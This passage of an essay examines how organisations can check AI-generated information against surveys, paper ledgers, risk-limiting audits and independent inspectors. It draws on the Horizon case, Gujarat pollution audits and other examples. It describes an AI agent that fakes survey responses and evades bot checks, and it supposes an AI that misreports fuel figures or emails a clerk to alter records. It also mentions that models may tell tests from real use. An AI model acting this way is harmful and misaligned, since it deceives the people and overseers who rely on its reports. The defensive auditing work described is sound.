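Governments and companies usually learn what large groups of people think through surveys, many of which recruit respondents online, where researchers never meet them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys. For each survey, it took on a persona with traits such as age, education and income, and it remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent. It could imitate human mouse movements and type with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as writing code in the programming language Fortran, the agent nearly always declined.

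A few dozen fake answers can reverse the result of a close poll. A two-point lead among 1,600 people is a lead of 32 people, so 33 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed who was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Each fake response would have cost about five cents to produce.

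But completing a questionnaire is easier than getting into a survey panel and staying there. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood never tested whether an agent could keep an account, build up a believable history and take many surveys without the platform noticing. They also want researchers to distinguish autonomous agents from people who use a language model to help with their answers. Their objection still seems sound, although the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply, one of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

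*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more directly by trying 12 detection tests on 211 people surveyed in person, several AI agents, and respondents from seven online platforms. The best five tests flagged 2.4% of the people surveyed in person and every commercial agent given simple instructions. On the platforms, they flagged between 6% of respondents (Prolific) and 41% (Amazon's Mechanical Turk, reached through the company CloudResearch). Some of these flagged respondents may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as much more acceptable than the people surveyed in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

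One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, never got caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and each survey cost $6.23 to run but paid $1. Zhang and colleagues think agents like this are unlikely to be common because they lose money. That is less reassuring about a foreign government or a lobby group, which doesn't need to make a profit, than about fraudsters who live off survey payments. At that price, 52 fake responses would cost about $324, although the attacker would also need accounts, an invitation to the right survey and knowledge of its tests.

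Even real respondents may pass on an AI's answers. Westwood cites a 2024 sample of Prolific users in which 34.3% reported using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. These attempts don't prove that they used a language model, but if many did, a minister who asks why people oppose a policy may read the same reasons his own AI would have given him. Other respondents are dishonest without any AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes networks of people who share tips for getting into surveys, trade worker identification numbers, and may not live in the country the survey is about.

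Recruiting respondents by post is more reliable. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* explains that Pew mails letters to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can volunteer. Its respondents take fewer than two surveys a month on average, at $11 each. Someone using AI to answer them would earn about $22 a month, whereas Pew imagines a fraudster with five bot accounts making $30,000 from surveys that anyone can join. Pew is defending its own method, but Westwood also thinks that sampling by address is probably immune to his attack. A person who gets the letter can still ask a chatbot what to answer, but that spoils only one response. Recruiting by post takes more time, labour and money, and cuts to official statistics put similar household surveys at risk.

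None of this helps if nobody was surveyed. In 2026, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited a poll by Median as a sign that her campaign was gaining momentum, then deleted the post when the poll turned out to be fake, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Some companies openly ask an AI what the public would say, a practice called silicon sampling. Pew refuses to do this, and mentions research in which AI's estimates of public opinion stereotyped groups and understated disagreement. A leader who used a silicon sample to check an AI's account of public opinion would be comparing one AI with another.

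### Asking the people behind 20,000 comments

Public consultations are easier to flood than surveys, because anyone may comment. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. An item on the board's agenda normally draws fewer than half a dozen comments, but more than 20,000 opposing the fees had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy tools, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

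The district's staff grew suspicious and, as staff running a human channel should, wrote to roughly 175 of the people named on the comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that only five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them.

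Three denials from five respondents is very little evidence. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of comments that the named people hadn't sent could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who had never written to the district might have ignored its message, or might have been angrier and more likely to answer. The district drew no definitive conclusion. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) says that a majority of those who responded denied sending the comments, which is true but could lead readers to assume more than three people did.

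It also isn't clear how the campaign used AI or whether the comments decided the vote. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran it, says the campaign made it easy for residents to voice their concerns, and CiviClick's chief executive claims to have contacted over half a million people. Agency insiders think the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But the board had also heard from many local businesses, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which mass comments had little measurable influence on final federal rules, though members of a local board may react differently to mass emails.

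The district used the right method but needed a much higher response rate. It could have picked 200 commenters at random before the vote, telephoned them, and visited those who didn't pick up. If 150 had answered and 90 of them had denied writing their comments, the board would have known that about 60% of the comments from reachable people were false, give or take 8 percentage points. Ten people were enough to expose a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where residents told reporters that emails in their names were forged, but their accounts couldn't show how common the forgeries were.

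South Coast is now considering human verification for every comment. That would burden honest commenters, and Planning Magazine notes that online comments allow people to take part who can't easily come to a meeting because of caring duties, shift jobs or disabilities. Most commenters would have to do nothing extra if South Coast instead checked a random sample afterwards.

### Visits, stock counts and telephone calls

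Companies can check their AI in similar ways. An AI summary of customer complaints will miss customers who have given up complaining, however good the AI is. A chief executive who reads such a summary every week could visit a few customers each quarter, including some who have left, and write down what she hears before looking at the summary. Somebody should draw the names at random from the invoices, because a sales manager would choose satisfied customers.

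A physical stock count works best if the counters don't know what the inventory system expects them to find. If the sheet shows 48, a tired counter who gets 47 will often write 48. Counters should also open the boxes and check in both directions. Picking entries from the system and looking for them on the shelves reveals missing goods, while picking goods from the shelves and looking them up reveals unrecorded ones. If 3% of the pallets in the system don't exist, a search for 100 random pallets has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

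Mulligan notes that deepfake scams have fooled sophisticated businesses, so calls to suppliers need more care than they used to. The buyer should dial a number from an old signed contract, not one from the latest email, and ask for somebody he has met. Questions about physical things, such as how many lorries left on Tuesday, are harder to answer from a script than whether the order is on schedule. But the supplier may still lie to keep the contract, or read out what its own AI planning tool predicts. The buyer can ask to see the warehouse but, unlike an inspector with legal powers, usually can't insist.

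### Volume, speed and honesty

Human collection is slow and covers little. An interviewer who makes six visits a day needs about eight months to complete 1,000 interviews. An agent in a hostile capital may need days to arrange a safe meeting, but a minister in a crisis may have to decide within hours. Human channels therefore suit a few questions that the organisation has chosen in advance and can't replace the AI's coverage of everything else.

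People aren't honest by default either, and even an honest source can mislead. Two of the veterans in The Cipher Brief once ran well-placed agents whose reports checked out for months. The agents had learned what their handlers wanted to hear and begun to fill gaps with inference, so some of their later reporting was plausible but wrong.

The best-known case of deliberate deception is that of an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the Germans passed his claims to the Americans. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council as fact. He cited Curveball and three other sources, who seemed to corroborate the story, but American military intelligence had already labelled one of the three a fabricator,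 and the warning didn't reach the people who prepared the speech. CIA officers didn't get to question Curveball until 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq. Nobody ever found the laboratories, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made them up.

No AI was involved in the Curveball case. The human channel failed because the people who relied on Curveball could not question him and had not properly checked the sources that seemed to support him. He was a trained engineer who could talk convincingly about the equipment. A fabricator today could get much of that knowledge from a language model and use AI to fake photographs of the laboratories.

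## Analog and air-gapped records, and how to check digital files against them

Even honest people forget what they saw, and a source can change his story. An organisation can guard against both problems by having somebody record observations as they happen, in a form that no AI system can later rewrite. The record can be analog, such as ink on paper, or digital if it is kept on air-gapped equipment, which has no network connection to other systems.

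### A ledger at a fuel depot

Suppose the minister from the mobilisation example also wants to know how long his own country's fuel reserves would last in a war. An AI system gathers gauge readings from 200 depots and reports that they would last 40 days.

To check that figure, the ministry could have a worker at each depot lower a measuring rod into every tank once a week. The worker writes the level, date and tank number in ink in a ledger with numbered pages, and signs the entry. A courier takes a carbon copy to a central archive. The courier and the archive clerk both sign for it, so the ministry can tell who held the page at every point. Once a month, an aide picks entries at random, a clerk reads out the figures, and the aide compares them with the AI system's figures for the same tanks.

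The worker has to take his reading before any AI has handled it. If he copies the level from a screen that an AI fills in, the ledger will preserve any mistakes the AI made. A printout of an AI summary isn't independent evidence about the fuel either, though it shows what the AI wrote on a certain day, which may help if someone later alters the summary. Scans and photographs need care too, since a program that sharpens blurred text could turn a 6 into an 8.

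A depot with an electronic gauge could instead write its readings to a disc that can be written only once. A cheaper way to protect a large file is to record its hash in the ledger. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash later differs from the one in the ledger, the ministry knows that the file has been changed, but not what it used to contain. With a full copy, the ministry could also restore the original contents.

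The monthly reading also checks that the archive is complete. If nobody opens the boxes until a war starts, the ministry may discover only then that half the depots stopped sending pages two years earlier.

### Software independence

The most fully developed version of this idea comes from elections. Many touchscreen voting machines of the early 2000s stored votes only in electronic memory. If a bug moved votes from one candidate to another, a recount would read the same wrong memory again. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed that officials avoid such machines. It defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected error or change in its software can't cause an undetectable error or change in the outcome.

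*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) suggests testing for this property by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software. If he could then change the outcome without being detected, the system depends on its software. Paper ballots marked by voters and counted by a scanner pass the test, because people can recount them by hand. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election. Similarly, a ministry that keeps a full copy of a file instead of just its hash can restore the original as well as detect a change.

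Some machines take a voter's choices on a screen and print the ballot. Rivest accepts these as software-independent only on the assumption that enough voters will read the printed ballot and report errors. By the same reasoning, an officer could let an AI type up his notes if he reads the page carefully and signs it before archiving. This is riskier than writing the page himself, because a tired officer may sign without reading.

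Electronic poll books list the people who have voted. If they leave no paper trace, nobody can check whether the number of ballots is right, even if every ballot is on paper. A ministry would make a similar mistake if it let an AI keep the only index of its paper archive. An aide who drew a random sample of pages from that index would never pick one the AI had removed from it.

Rivest argues that officials should verify the election results rather than the voting system, so thorough software testing would not replace paper records. Testing machines on election day works only if malicious code can't tell a test from real voting, and METR has a similar concern about the tests that Anthropic runs on its models. Rivest also doubts that running different vendors' systems side by side would help much, and evidence that AI models share many of their errors supports his scepticism.

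### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Software independence only makes it possible to detect errors, so officials can use a risk-limiting audit to check whether an error changed the outcome. As Stark (2023) defines it, the audit never changes a correct outcome. If the reported outcome is wrong, the chance that the audit fails to correct it is at most the risk limit, which officials set in advance at, for example, 5%.

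Take an election with a million ballots in which, according to the scanners, Alice beat Bob by 51% to 49%, or 20,000 votes. The audit would run as follows:

1. Officials check that they can trust the paper. They inspect the seals and custody logs and compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) calls this a compliance audit.
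2. They draw up a ballot manifest, a list of the containers and the number of ballots in each. Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) treats this as a requirement for every audit of this type.
3. They lock or publish the scanners' reading of each ballot, so that nobody can alter it later.
4. They pick ballots at random, for example by rolling dice in public to start a random number generator.
5. People fetch those ballots, read them by eye and compare each one with the scanner's reading.
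6. If the readings match closely enough, the audit stops. Otherwise officials draw more ballots and, if the doubt remains, count all of them by hand. The hand count then replaces the reported result.

If officials drew the sample before locking the scanners' readings, anyone who controlled the software could correct the records of the sampled ballots and leave the rest false. The compliance audit is equally necessary, because even an accurate count of substituted ballots would confirm the wrong winner.

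The number of ballots to check depends on the margin. One misread ballot can change Alice's lead by at most two votes, when a scanner reads a vote for Bob as a vote for her. So if she didn't really win, the scanners must have misread at least 10,000 ballots, or 1% of the total. The chance that *n* random ballots include none of these is at most 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% when *n* is 299. If people compare 299 ballots and find no discrepancy, they can stop. Auditors normally plan for slightly more, so that an occasional harmless discrepancy doesn't force them to extend the audit.

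Some scanners don't keep a record that people can match to a particular piece of paper. Officials can then use ballot polling, in which they read random ballots and see whether Alice leads by enough in the sample. *DiffSum* (2015) gives an approximate sample size for BRAVO, a well-known polling method, where *α* is the risk limit and *m* is the margin:

$$n \approx \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2} = \frac{2\ln(20)}{0.02^2} \approx 15{,}000$$

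Polling takes so many ballots because it has to distinguish a small lead from random variation. In a sample of 299 ballots, Alice would lead by six on average, but chance would typically move that lead by about 17 in either direction. In a sample of 15,000, she would lead by 300 on average, and chance would typically move that lead by about 122.

| Margin | Ballots to check if people compare each with its machine record | Ballots to check if people only poll |
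|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 600 |
| 2% | 299 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 598 | 60,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,197 | 240,000 |

These figures use a 5% risk limit and assume that the reported result is accurate. Halving the margin doubles the sample needed for a comparison audit but quadruples the sample needed for a polling audit. Even with better polling methods, close contests need large samples. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) presents a method that roughly halves the size of the first sample compared with one version of BRAVO. For a 90% chance of finishing in the first round of an audit of the 2016 presidential contest, the method would still have needed about 46,500 ballots in Florida, where the margin was 1.2%, compared with 94 in Alabama, where the margin was 29%.

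Comparing whole batches of ballots is also inefficient. People tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards in Georgia's 2022 audit, which used this method. Stark calculates that his method, which derives a substitute record for each card from the system's reported totals, would have needed about 1,300.

The minister's AI should therefore store a separate figure for each tank, along with the ledger page number. If it reported only a national total, the aide would have to add up the entries for every tank in the country to check it.

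Fuel levels are about as easy to check as ballots, because the number of tanks is known and each has one correct level. Interviews are much harder, because two careful people can summarise the same notes differently, so a mismatch doesn't prove the AI made a mistake. The aide can still compare names, dates and quantities. He can also ask somebody who knows the subject to read the full notes and judge whether the AI left out anything that could have changed the decision.

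### How many records to check

The reasoning behind the comparison audit works for any large file. If a share *p* of the records is false, the number of random checks that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them is

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 59 checks if 5% of the records are false, 299 if 1% are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are false. The size of the file hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The formula assumes that the clerk notices every discrepancy. If he overlooks one in five, he needs 373 checks instead of 299. He will probably overlook fewer if he writes down the figure from the paper record before he sees the digital one.

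If the aide finds one false record among 299, he can no longer say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the file's records are false. The limit rises to about 1.6%. He shouldn't keep drawing records until the numbers look better, because this gives a bad file several chances to pass. The formulas for risk-limiting audits allow for repeated looks at the data, but this simple one doesn't. The aide should also find out why the record was false, since a typing error is much less worrying than a deliberate change.

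Random checks can show that a file is reliable as a whole, but they are unlikely to catch a single decisive forgery. If the case for war rests on one intercepted order in a file of 10,000 documents, and that order is forged, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require checking 9,500 documents. Election auditors mostly avoid this problem because no single ballot can reverse a lead of 20,000 votes.

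For this reason, the ministry should fetch the original of every document on which a major decision rests, however few errors the random checks have found. A briefing that cites 12 documents requires 12 trips to the archive. Fetching these originals won't reveal a document that the AI left out. To look for omissions, the aide has to draw random pages from the archive and check whether each one is in the digital file and whether the briefing should have mentioned it. But random sampling will probably miss a single crucial omission, just as it would a single crucial forgery.

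Write-once discs have an advantage over paper because a simple program on an air-gapped computer can compare all 10,000 files with the copies on the discs and would find even one altered file. The program wouldn't find a document that was already false when somebody saved it to the disc.

### The Horizon convictions

The British Post Office shows what can happen when an organisation trusts a computer's record over the people who dispute it. From 2000, its branches had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied. Horizon was not an AI, but its errors affected the people who relied on its figures in the same way an AI's would. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how it worked. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. The sub-postmaster, who ran the branch, declared the actual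 cash every day. If there was less than Horizon had calculated, he had to make up the difference. He couldn't dispute the figure in the system. He could only ring a helpline, and the Post Office still treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt if he did.

A High Court judge found in 2019 that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause apparent shortfalls, a finding that the Court of Appeal's *R Post Office Limited v White R Post Office Limited v Cameron* (2022) repeats. By that 2019 ruling, the Post Office had used Horizon's data to prosecute sub-postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and some 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. The judges in the Hamilton case quashed 39 of 42 convictions, as the Court of Appeal (2021) noted in a later judgment.

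People therefore did check the computer against physical reality every day. But a cash count shows only how much money is in the branch. To know how much should have been there, the Post Office relied on Horizon's own record of the transactions. A sub-postmaster with an independent paper receipt for every transaction could have added them up and perhaps shown where Horizon went wrong. An organisation designing an independent record needs to ask which number the record could settle in a dispute, the amount present or the amount expected.

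Fujitsu held a more detailed record, a log of every keystroke at the branches, from which it could trace each transaction. But the sub-postmasters didn't control the log, and Fujitsu could alter a branch's data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu also kept files on Horizon's known bugs, which the Post Office had a contractual right to see. As far as the appeal judges knew, the Post Office had not disclosed those files in any of the 42 prosecutions. A company that buys an AI system could avoid part of this problem by having someone other than the supplier store a copy of the logs.

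The Post Office had reasons to ignore records that contradicted Horizon, and better records would not have removed those reasons. In August 2010, Rod Ismay, a senior manager, wrote a report that considered whether to commission an independent review of Horizon. He warned that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its systems, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". The Post Office didn't commission a review until 2012. The public inquiry later concluded that its managers "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*.

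Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether this should change. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the Ministry of Justice wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. This is close to the difference between an AI's summary of the fuel reserves and a disc with the original gauge readings. The distinction seems sensible, although a camera that enhances its pictures with AI would be hard to classify.

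The UK government attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and correctly points out that a new presumption wouldn't stop anyone from misleading a court. But it also accepts that reform could make it easier for defendants to challenge a computer's figures. A sub-postmaster without access to the logs could hardly produce the evidence that the existing presumption required of him.

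### Danzig's proposal and its results

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed analog safeguards before AI systems were writing briefings. *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014) argues that the United States should give up some of the benefits of digital technology in the systems its security depends on. In his summary, reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, Danzig recommends stripping systems down so that they do less and have fewer weak points, and adding people and other non-digital elements so that the country doesn't depend on software alone.

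Danzig also proposed a minimum standard, which is that digital insecurity should never reach the point where the United States would probably be unwilling to make, or unable to act on, a decision fundamental to its security. He was writing about cyberattacks, but the standard applies equally to a president who hesitates because they can't tell whether an AI's summary of an attack is accurate.

In *Danzig*, Walsh (2015) interviewed Danzig about the analog part of the plan. Danzig was thinking of physical systems such as power grids, where an attacker could damage the equipment while the screens showed that all was well. With an analog instrument in place, the attacker "can't control both your system and your ability to perceive your system". Danzig didn't expect the analog part to keep attackers out or protect secrets. He also suggested adding a person to some automated processes. A system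 that issues passwords, for example, could pause for human approval if requests rose to ten times the normal number.

Danzig conceded that a determined, well-resourced attacker could get around such measures, and thought their main value was making attacks harder and perhaps more visible. His argument is strongest for quantities that an instrument can measure directly, such as the fuel level that a measuring rod shows in a tank. It is weaker for questions such as what a foreign government intends to do, which no instrument can measure.

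US Senators Angus King and Jim Risch took up part of the idea when they introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which the Senate passed in December 2018, according to Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018). A 2015 Russian cyberattack that cut power in parts of Ukraine inspired them. Ukrainian operators restored service fairly quickly with manual backups, according to PubKGroup.

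The Act, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces, became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. It set up a two-year pilot to evaluate ways of isolating and defending the most critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems". Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Companies could choose whether to take part, and the law gave regulators no new powers.

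The results don't seem to include many analog devices. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists an engineering strategy, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, model system designs and 20 categories of vulnerability, but no trial of an analog backup. A final report was due by law within two years of the first spending, but the department's page describes it only as "coming soon".

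British advice is more modest and probably easier to follow. In October 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre suggested that organisations keep their plans for a cyberattack on paper or offline, including how staff would communicate without work email. The government also wrote to chief executives recommending physical copies, according to the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. Attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover had emptied shelves and halted production lines that year. The centre counted 204 nationally significant incidents, up from 89 the year before.

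This advice is meant for attacks in which criminals lock a company's files, which everybody notices within minutes. The minister worries about an AI misreporting the fuel level, which could go unnoticed because all the screens keep working. A paper plan can reveal that error only if the folder also contains facts to compare with the screens. A company that already prints its stock lists and supplier contacts every month for an emergency could use the same pages to check its AI, provided the figures come from the original records and not from the AI's summaries of them.

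### Where offline records fail

An air gap is often less complete than its owners believe. *Restoring Trust* describes how engineering organisations undermine their air gaps by connecting the isolated network to the office network through a firewall, letting vendors log in remotely to diagnose faults, or carrying in updates on flash drives. Some also run control systems and safety systems over the same connections, so a fault or an intruder can reach both. Anthropic also did not notice at first that its models had internet access during an evaluation.

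Comparing the two versions can breach the air gap, because somebody has to bring them together. If the aide plugs a flash drive from the ministry's network into the archive computer, he may introduce malicious software. Moving information only out of the archive is safer. The archive can print the sampled records or copy them to a new disc, and the aide can compare them on another machine while the original stays in the archive.

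Insiders can defeat all of this without any technical skill. The depot worker might invent the levels because he doesn't want to climb the tanks in winter, or because he is selling the fuel. An AI might not need access to the ledger if it could email a clerk a convincing order to "correct" an entry. The ministry can require two people to sign each reading, make staff cross out mistakes so the old figure stays legible, and put the two copies under different managers. A dishonest worker would then need an accomplice at the depot and another in the archive. Paper at least makes large-scale tampering laborious. To falsify the national total, someone would have to alter ledgers at many of the 200 depots, whereas one change to the AI system could alter every figure at once.

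Records can also become unreadable. Thermal paper fades, recordable discs degrade, and the ministry may one day have no drive that can read the discs. Rivest points out that records must be good and durable enough for people to use in an audit. For a disc archive, this means keeping working drives, copying the contents to new discs every few years, and comparing the copies with the originals before discarding the originals. A second archive in another city protects against fire and flood.

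If a clerk takes ten minutes to find, read and refile a page, 299 checks take about 50 hours. That may be acceptable for a monthly routine, but it is too slow for a minister who has to decide by tonight. Preparing the list of records can take even longer than checking them. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) therefore replaces the exact ballot manifest with an approximate one, and uses a statistical check to confirm that its total error is small compared with the margin. In a model of a California election with a 3% margin, this makes a comparison audit about 438 times faster and a polling audit 27 times faster. Similarly, a ministry that wants to detect a 5% error rate probably doesn't need a perfect index of its archive, as long as it has a good estimate of how many pages the index is missing.

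An approximate index is enough for random checks, but it won't find every page about a particular subject. If the minister asks which depots reported leaks last spring, somebody may have to read thousands of ledger pages. It is reasonable for the ministry to scan the whole archive and let an AI search it if a person opens the original of each page the AI finds, although the US move to electronic-only archives will leave fewer paper originals. But if the AI finds no leaks, there is no page to open, and the minister has to rely on the AI's answer. For the few questions the minister expects to ask in a crisis, a clerk should keep a separate list by hand as the pages arrive.

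## Independent inspectors

A fuel depot's ledger is only as reliable as the worker who fills it in, so a ministry may want to send an outside inspector to measure the fuel in the tanks with her own rod. The people she inspects often have something to lose from what she finds, which gives them a reason to influence her or whoever controls her work.

### Five ways to spoil an inspection

The ministry should choose the depots she visits at random, though it can add a few it is worried about. If the depot managers chose, they would offer her full tanks. If the ministry's AI chose by scoring each depot for risk, it might also rate as safe a depot whose fuel it misreports. The visits should also be unannounced, because a week's warning gives a manager time to borrow a tanker of fuel from a neighbour.

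Somebody also has to pay the inspector. If the depots hire their own inspectors, strict inspectors will lose customers to lenient ones. Many regulators accept this arrangement anyway, and the US Federal Aviation Administration even delegates part of aircraft certification to the manufacturers' own employees.

The inspector needs an instrument that the depot doesn't control. If she reads the level off the depot's electronic gauge, she will only learn whether the manager copied it correctly. She can avoid this by measuring with her own rod, but if she types the readings into an app that uses AI to "correct" unlikely values, her evidence will again depend on AI.

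The raw readings can also get lost after the visit. If the inspector gives them to the depot's owner, who writes the final report, he may leave out the worst tanks. If the ministry's AI condenses 200 inspections into a page, it may do the same. The inspector can protect the readings by sending a copy to the paper archive before anyone else sees them.

Finally, a bad inspection result needs a consequence. Managers will stop worrying about inspections if a half-empty depot leads only to a letter. But a very harsh penalty can backfire, because it raises the bribe a manager is willing to pay and may make a sympathetic inspector reluctant to report him.

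### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat used to get several of these choices wrong. From 1996, its most polluting factories had to undergo a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules let the regulator strike off auditors who cheated, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Still, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

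In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly moved about half of 473 plants around two large cities to a new system for two years. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

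Towards the end, the engineers also back-checked some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' numbers fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80% without replacing the auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one. Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions.

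Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because higher pay alone would leave auditors free to take bribes too, and back-checks alone would leave lenient auditors popular with the plants that hire them. This seems right, and it suggests that a ministry shouldn't adopt only the cheapest part. Some cheating also continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

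The back-checks worked although they covered only a fifth of the readings. An auditor who fakes one reading has an 80% chance of escaping a back-check, but if he fakes ten, his chance of escaping every back-check falls to 11%. Our ministry could use the same approach at its depots by paying the inspectors itself, assigning them by lot and having a second inspector remeasure one tank in five. The second inspector shouldn't compete for the same work. In Gujarat, the colleges had no customers to please because they could never have audited these plants directly.

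### Road audits in Indonesia

An honest inspector can still miss most of what is wrong. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a gravel road with a government grant of about $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages, and his staff told them before construction began that an audit was certain. A letter from the government's audit agency confirmed this about two months later. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

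To measure theft, Olken needed a figure that didn't come from the villages or the auditors. He sent engineers to dig ten holes at random points in each road and measure the sand, rock and gravel. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand blows off lorries or sinks into the ground, so the team built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears without theft. The missing money was the difference between what a village claimed to have spent and what the engineers estimated the road had cost.

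About 28% of road spending was missing in villages with the normal chance of an audit, compared with 19% in villages where an audit was certain. The size of the drop depends somewhat on the statistical method, and in one version it was only about five percentage points, which could have been due to chance. When Olken included the smaller structures built alongside the roads, the drop was about nine points whichever method he used. The threat of an audit seems to explain most of the drop, since the engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place.

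Almost a fifth of the money was still missing even when everyone knew that the auditors were coming. Corruption among the auditors doesn't fully explain this, because villages that scored better on their administrative checks also had less money missing. The auditors found some problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually a paperwork fault, such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, which looks suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to fear from a public reading of the findings, and Olken estimates that the certainty of an audit would have cut the missing share in their villages to about 6%.

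The cheating was also concentrated where it was hard to see. Villages hardly inflated the prices of materials such as gravel, which anybody can find out. They overstated the quantities, which nobody could check without digging. When an audit was certain, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. Similarly, a depot inspector who always measures the depth of the liquid in the tanks but never tests whether it is fuel may encourage managers to top them up with water.

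Inspections can also make other people less watchful. Olken handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, some with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average amount of missing money barely changed. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, build on the same experiment and find that participation substantially reduced the missing money in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. Villagers may have decided that the auditors would deal with the missing money. A ministry that appoints inspectors should therefore check that its own staff still report what they notice.

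### China's air monitors

Gujarat and Indonesia used human inspectors, whereas in China an automatic system exposed what people had been doing. Chinese cities used to collect air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which didn't validate them. Local officials' promotions depended partly on those readings. Starting around 2012, the government connected the stations to a network that sent the data to the capital in real time, with cities joining on different dates.

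*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after that date. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, immediately jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed up. Joining the network should not have changed the readings if officials had been reporting honestly. Since the average afterwards was about 100, the cities had apparently been reporting about two-thirds of the true concentration.

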